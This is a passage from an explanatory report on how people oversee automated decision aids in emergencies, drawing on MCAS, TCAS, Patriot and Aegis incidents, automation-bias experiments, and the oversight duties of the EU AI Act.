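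Adding choices makes it harder to keep these devices simple. Small children need a lower dose of electricity, and manufacturers have designed different ways to select it. To find the easiest and fastest method, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, randomly assigned 90 laypeople to one of three training devices. Users had to change the pads on the first, use a special key on the second, and press a button on the third. Even with a simple switch, a first-time user has to realise that the device has a child mode.

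An AED works for newcomers partly because it requires so little judgement. An untrained bystander cannot read a heart trace, so they would have no good grounds for overruling the device if it wrongly advised against a shock. Its success is therefore strong evidence that people can follow a correct aid with little or no practice, but almost no evidence about whether they could catch a wrong one. Designers can accept that bystanders cannot check the advice, because the device makes one narrow decision that can be tested thoroughly in advance. A control-room aid that has to distinguish many faults, some of which may have damaged its own sensors, still needs an operator who can question its advice.

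### Automation that pilots had not heard of

An AED explains what it is doing as it works, but the crews in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents had to deal with a system that gave them no explanation. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted without recommending anything or waiting for approval, so it was not a decision aid. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The accidents show how trained crews coped with the effects of unfamiliar automation, but because MCAS gave no advice, they cannot show whether people follow or overrule advice from an unfamiliar aid.

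On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

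Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They did not know about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor that was moving the tail and flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot was in the cockpit, which may have helped. Like the dynamic-positioning operators, they had a safe response that did not depend on finding the cause.

In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it immediately. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting instruments. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that designers could assume pilots would react within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had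 taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

After the first accident, Boeing and the US aviation regulator sent airlines instructions for handling such a failure, but these did not prevent the second accident, on 10 March 2019. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the motor, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail far enough with the hand-operated wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

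Ethiopian investigators (2022) blamed the repeated commands from MCAS, which had again received false sensor data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. Even if the NTSB is right, the written instructions did not give this crew enough help. Besides knowing that the tail might move by itself, they had to work out what was happening amid several alarms while the aircraft gained speed.

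### Knowing the aid but not the situation

Being new to an aid is different from being new to the emergency in which it is used. A plant operator who uses an aid only in a crisis may hardly know it, despite knowing the plant's recent history well. A specialist called in from outside may know the aid well but have to catch up on what has happened.

Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2015), in *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations*, tested people in the specialist's position. NASA was studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot instead of two, with help from an operator on the ground. For this to save money, each operator would have to look after several aircraft, and might know little about one that suddenly needed help.

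The researchers gave 35 experienced commercial pilots about three and a half hours of training at a simulated ground station. Each pilot then handled six problems that required diverting to another airport, such as a failed hydraulic pump or a critically ill passenger. In two of them, the pilot had not seen the flight before. In another two, the pilot had already been monitoring the flight as one of ten aircraft, and in the other two, its captain had also called earlier about something minor. The station displayed the weather and the aircraft's instruments, and its planning aid listed the best runways for an emergency landing. Every pilot had the same training and used the same equipment throughout, so the comparison isolates the effect of already knowing the flight.

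Prior knowledge of the flight made little difference. Every few minutes, the pilots answered a question about the situation, and the share of correct answers did not differ significantly between conditions. Pilots who had not seen the flight before answered in 5.0 seconds on average, faster than those who had only monitored it (6.7 seconds) but not significantly faster than those who had also spoken to the captain (5.4 seconds). Afterwards, pilots in all three conditions gave similar ratings of their own effectiveness and of how hard it had been to gather information.

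Earlier knowledge can become useless when an emergency changes the task. After an engine failure, the arrival time at the original destination no longer matters, but the weather at the nearest airport does. Earlier knowledge can also cause confusion. Some pilots who had been watching several aircraft were unsure whether a problem belonged to the aircraft they were now helping or to the previous caller's. Overall, the pilots rated starting fresh as slightly safer.

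These results come from answers to questions and from the pilots' own ratings, so they do not establish that the flights went equally well. The pilots also had good displays and a captain who had been on board from the start and could explain what had happened. Brandt and colleagues tested only mid-flight problems and caution that an operator might not catch up in time during an aborted take-off or landing. They also did not test whether someone new to the flight would notice if the planning aid recommended the wrong runway.

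Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested people with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an AI. In one version, with 90 people, the AI was right only 60 per cent of the time and failed under a condition that participants had to discover. In another, the AI was always right. Some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the probe's angle of entry, while others went straight to the charts for the proposed landing. Across the two versions, participants who saw the background information first made better decisions, both before and after hearing the AI's advice. They were also better at working out when the AI would be wrong.

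The background information may not account for all of the benefit. Participants who received it were also told whether the AI considered the conditions safe, which was always correct advice that the others lacked. They also had six practice rounds and unlimited time, unlike someone who first opens an aid after an alarm.

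## Can training and drills replace regular use?

Someone who will use an aid only in emergencies can still practise with it beforehand, and the instructor can make the aid fail. But people may not apply what they practised to a different kind of failure, and they may do well in a drill only because they know what is coming.

### Practising with an aid that fails

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to use the diagnostic aid in AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. One group heard only that the aid could fail, while the other saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

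In the test that followed, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid significantly more thoroughly, opening more of the readings needed to verify its advice. The effect on commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, is less clear. Five of the 24 people (21 per cent) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them could have been statistically significant only if all five were in the same group.

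Better evidence comes from the experiment with 88 students described earlier, in which one early failure reduced commission errors from 20 to 5 per cent. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also report in *Misuse of automation* that the extra checking did not make these students significantly slower to decide, so more thorough checking need not take much time, even in an emergency.

In both experiments, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice and another during the test. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether practice with one kind of failure protects people from another. After a day of finding faults by hand, 24 engineering students trained with the aid on ten faults. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For half of them, it failed to report two of the ten faults. The students wrote down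 every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they would all know if the aid had missed a fault.

The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers excluded one student who had not followed instructions. The table shows how many of the others made an error each time the aid failed.

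| Training | First missed alarm | Second missed alarm | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only heard about failures | 80% | 22% | about 74% |
| Practised with missed alarms | 18% | 18% | about 74% |

The training worked well for missed alarms. Students who had practised with them opened about 19 readings a minute in the quiet periods before faults, compared with about 14 for the others, and far more of them noticed the first fault that the aid failed to report. The groups were small, with about ten people in each, but the difference was statistically significant.

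By the second missed alarm, the students who had only heard about failures had nearly caught up. The first had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. But in a real plant, the first missed alarm might cause an accident, so it is much better for operators to experience one in a simulator.

Practice with missed alarms did not help students catch the aid's wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. The training had not made students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly either. On average, they opened only 60 per cent of the relevant readings. Those who caught the error had opened 89 per cent while the aid was working properly, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it.

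The reverse also seems to hold. Bahner and colleagues report that people who had practised with wrong diagnoses did not check the system more while the aid was silent. They conclude that people judge an aid's functions separately and that training therefore has to include failures of each main function. In a 1996 study, by contrast, Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

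Judging each of the aid's functions separately makes sense if they fail for unrelated reasons. But if one damaged sensor could both prevent an alarm and cause a wrong diagnosis, an operator who notices a missed alarm should also doubt the next diagnosis. The students may also have learned a habit, such as checking the readings more often when nothing was happening, without forming an opinion about the aid's reliability.

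Suppose half of an aid's failures are missed alarms and half are wrong diagnoses. With the error rates from this experiment, people who had only heard about failures would mishandle about 77 per cent of the first failures they met, compared with about 46 per cent for people who had practised with missed alarms. A drill that also included wrong diagnoses might have reduced errors much further, but no drill can include a failure that the instructors have not thought of.

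Parasuraman and Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But the students whom Skitka taught about commission and omission errors followed fewer wrong instructions. These findings could both be true if training reduces such errors without eliminating them. The AutoCAMS results fit this explanation, since some people who had experienced failures still followed a wrong diagnosis.

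The missed-alarm experiment also tested students on the day they trained, so it cannot show how much of their extra caution would remain in an emergency five months after a drill.

### An order to climb or descend

Airline pilots practise using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which runs throughout a flight but issues instructions to climb or descend only when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots are therefore used to having the system on board, but few have much experience of following its instructions in a real emergency.

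TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with the aircraft's identity and altitude. It uses these replies to estimate how soon the aircraft could collide. It first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft and alerts them to be ready to act. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or keep the vertical speed within a certain range. When both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate over a data link so that their instructions are compatible. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, points out that TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so another aircraft may be nearby even when TCAS gives no alert.

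The crew follows the advisory and tells air traffic control if doing so takes the aircraft away from its assigned course or altitude. Once TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew returns to the last assigned altitude, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

Pilots have very little time to respond to a resolution advisory. OPSGROUP's *TCAS Trouble* explains that one typically comes about 25 seconds before a possible collision, and that pilots should respond within five. A common instruction is to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If we ignore the time the aircraft takes to reach that rate, a pilot who responds after five seconds will have climbed 500 feet by the time the two aircraft meet, while one who responds after 15 seconds will have climbed only 250.

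On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued a command to climb, and the Boeing's issued a command to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS command, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

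The German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS advisory. They also found that the international and national rules and the manuals for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had conflicting orders and no consistent rule for choosing between them, a problem that practice in flying an advisory quickly would not have resolved.

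In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures to make the rule clearer. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. This leaves little room for judgement, as with the defibrillator in the previous section. The rule makes sense because a pilot who descends against an advisory to climb may be moving towards an aircraft whose crew is correctly obeying its own advisory.

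### How often do pilots obey?

Researchers can check compliance by comparing the advisory that an aircraft's transponder reported with the aircraft's movement on radar. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, did this with air traffic control radar for *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and air traffic controllers summarise 12 months of EUROCONTROL data. Pilots followed only 38 per cent of the resolution advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases.

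Compliance depends on the type of advisory. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), a set of slides, reports that the most frequent instruction was to level off. For instructions to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 30 per cent, and reactions in the opposite direction reached 22 per cent. Earlier US radar studies found compliance of 41 per cent for climbs and 59 per cent for descents.

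These numbers probably overstate the danger. Radar data can lag by up to three seconds, and the tracking software may miscalculate how fast an aircraft is climbing, so some correct responses may look late or wrong. In US radar data, about half of the advisories came when the aircraft were already a safe 500 feet apart in altitude. A pilot who could see the other aircraft levelling off may have correctly judged that there was no need to react.

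Still, the slides also report that the aircraft were significantly closer vertically at their closest point when pilots did not respond correctly. SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) notes that EUROCONTROL had identified pilots' failure to follow these advisories as one of Europe's top five operational safety hazards.

The radar data show that rehearsal and a clear rule do not guarantee compliance. They do not show whether more regular use would help, because no airline pilots receive these orders daily, which leaves no group for comparison. The data also do not show why a pilot failed to comply. The pilot might have forgotten the training, trusted a controller, or had the other aircraft in sight.

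Some evidence suggests that better training can help. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that a training programme was effective, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference. Pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs, but on average their vertical speed was within the required range for 96.6 per cent of the advisory's duration, so a pilot can fail a strict test of full compliance by reacting slightly late.

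Pritchett and Fleming also tested letting the aircraft carry out the advisory automatically. This made full compliance more common overall, but greatly reduced compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Perhaps pilots intervened because the manoeuvre at first seemed to take them towards the danger. Pilots who understood why TCAS sometimes issues such advisories might be more willing to accept them.

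Sometimes the training itself may be poor. *TCAS RA Survey* describes a 2011 incident in which two Air Inuit aircraft came into head-to-head conflict over the eastern shore of Hudson Bay after one left its assigned altitude. The investigation found an inappropriate autoflight setting and shortcomings in the airline's TCAS training. IFATCA wants recurrent training to cover how the system works and its limits, as well as how to respond.

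### Drills that pilots can see coming

A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure can prepare the response in advance. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how pilots respond without that warning. They tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind close to the ground; and an engine failure at take-off. Each pilot faced these events both as they are usually presented in training and in a less predictable way.

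When the events came in the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly, but when the events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. The same pilots faced both forms, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result. Casner, Geven and Williams thought that standard training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognising the problem and choosing a response.

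They did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. A Dutch team measured surprise in a 2017 simulator experiment, using questionnaires and physiological measurements, and found that it made it harder for airline pilots to recover from a stall the way they had learned.

The following year, a Dutch team tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots. In a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft, each pilot practised 14 short runs with engine or rudder failures. The pilots had to learn to control the aircraft when its engines pulled unequally, and to keep enough speed for its control surfaces to work.

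The ten pilots in the control group knew in advance which failure would occur, and repeated the same exercises in blocks. Before they met each type of failure, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their exercises alternated between types of failure, and the side, timing and wind varied. They took longer than the control group to identify the problems during practice. Both groups flew for about half an hour and enjoyed the training equally.

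The main test combined the failures in a new way. One engine gradually lost power after the start of take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots given unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in flight. Three had added power when the aircraft stopped responding, which made the imbalance worse.

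After unpredictable practice, pilots used the throttles more effectively and found the events easier to understand, but they were not significantly faster at naming the failure. They seem to have learned how speed and unequal power affect the controls, a principle they could apply to a new situation.

The researchers also included a surprise unrelated to the practice, in which the speed indicator gradually started to read too low. This failure is more like an aid giving wrong information, because the instrument kept showing a plausible number. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the reading with the aircraft's angle, its climb rate or the feel of the controls. Those with unpredictable training took an average of 118 seconds to identify the problem and the others took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant.

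The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives no good evidence that practice with surprising engine failures makes people better at noticing a false reading. As in AutoCAMS, training helped where the test drew on what people had practised. Instructors who want operators to catch an aid's errors should probably include unpredictable ones in the drill. The test came soon after the practice, so it did not measure how well the skill lasts.

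Years of routine use may teach habits that drills leave out. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) describes a survey of 273 pilots at a major airline, all experienced in highly automated aircraft. Some said they read each change of automation mode aloud so that both pilots would notice it. Others compared the computer's predicted arrival times and fuel use with their own calculations, or chose simpler automation that kept them more involved. One treated the automation "like a bad copilot" while it was changing modes. Many of the pilots said they had developed these habits in daily work, independently of their training.

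This somewhat supports routine use, but only for people who use it to build good habits. The survey did not test whether these pilots caught more errors. One respondent, who assessed other pilots in flight, said most of them did not check the automation against the basic instrument data. Airlines could also teach good habits directly, so newcomers might not need years to acquire them.

### Knowing the routine but not the weak points

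The US Army's Patriot air-defence system illustrates how a crew can practise a procedure thoroughly and still know too little about when the system goes wrong. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them, for example as aircraft or missiles. Depending on the operating mode, the system either needs the crew's approval to launch or launches by itself unless the crew stops it. The second mode does more than advise, but the crew still has to recognise a wrong classification in time to stop a launch.

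On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the Tornado's friendly identification signal was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system again mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile.

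A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Such training is useful against a real missile, when delay may be fatal. But a crew that trains mainly for missile attacks gets little practice in checking whether a target the system has identified as a missile is actually an aircraft.

Real missile attacks were rare compared with friendly flights. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Iraq made nine ballistic-missile attacks. If the system had mistaken one in 4,500 friendly flights for a missile, false missiles would have been about as common as real attacks. A crew whose drills contained mostly real missiles would have learned to expect a much smaller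 share of false ones.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot for many years and examined the human causes of these shootings. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that the Army had relied too much on routine drills and had not given crews enough expertise to supervise the automation. Tests before the war had shown that the system could misclassify objects, but the Army had not corrected the problem or properly prepared operators for it. Crews could therefore operate the Patriot fluently but understand its weaknesses poorly.

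More hours of the same drills would probably not have helped much, because crews would have become faster at a procedure that assumed the classification was right. They needed to know which kinds of aircraft and flight paths could cause a wrong classification, what other evidence to look for, and when they could safely delay. They also needed good communications, because a unit that could not contact others had fewer ways to find out whether an aircraft was friendly.

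*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy system that tracks threats to ships and can also fire automatically. Kahn and colleagues consider the two systems similar in many ways, but find that the Army had placed more trust in Patriot's automatic operation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human judgement. Aegis crews adjust the rules for automatic action to their mission.

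Deciding the conditions under which the system is allowed to act automatically may help a crew to understand it, because they have to think about which harmless objects could also meet those conditions. This would be practice that neither routine monitoring nor a fast firing drill provides. Comparing ships with land units cannot prove that this practice prevents errors, because their crews, missions and surroundings differ.

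Aegis has not prevented every such disaster either. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members misinterpreted the data under stress and reported that the plane was descending towards the ship. Training people to doubt automation would not address that mistake, and too much doubt could make it more common.

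### What do the rules require?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in essential infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

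Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article requires a set number of hours with the system, regular drills or practice with deliberate failures. An employer might try to comply with a course that only tells people about failures, but in the missed-alarm experiment, 80 per cent of students who had only been told about failures overlooked the first missed alarm.

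These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so Articles 14 and 26 will not govern a system like the Patriot.

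A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that people still be able to recover from emergencies, or operate the system manually, if the automation fails. It mentions that using automation may weaken the skills they need for this. The standard also requires that users have an active role, because they cannot maintain awareness of a system just by watching it.

The FAA standard also requires developers to test automation both when it works and when it fails. These tests can reveal a design that operators cannot manage, but only the people who take part experience the failures. Operators who join later will not have had that experience unless training provides it.

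US rules for airline pilots are more specific. Since 2019, airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand after losing reliable information about their speed. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA also required special simulator training before pilots could return to the aircraft. The training included a false reading from the type of sensor that had triggered MCAS in both crashes.

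The airline pilot rules on speed indicators and MCAS show that regulators can require practice with misleading information as well as with equipment that has shut down, although neither system is a decision aid. The nuclear rule required training with and without the safety display, but not with a display that gives false information. Of the requirements considered here, only the two for airline pilots clearly call for that kind of practice, and neither covers automated decision aids in general.
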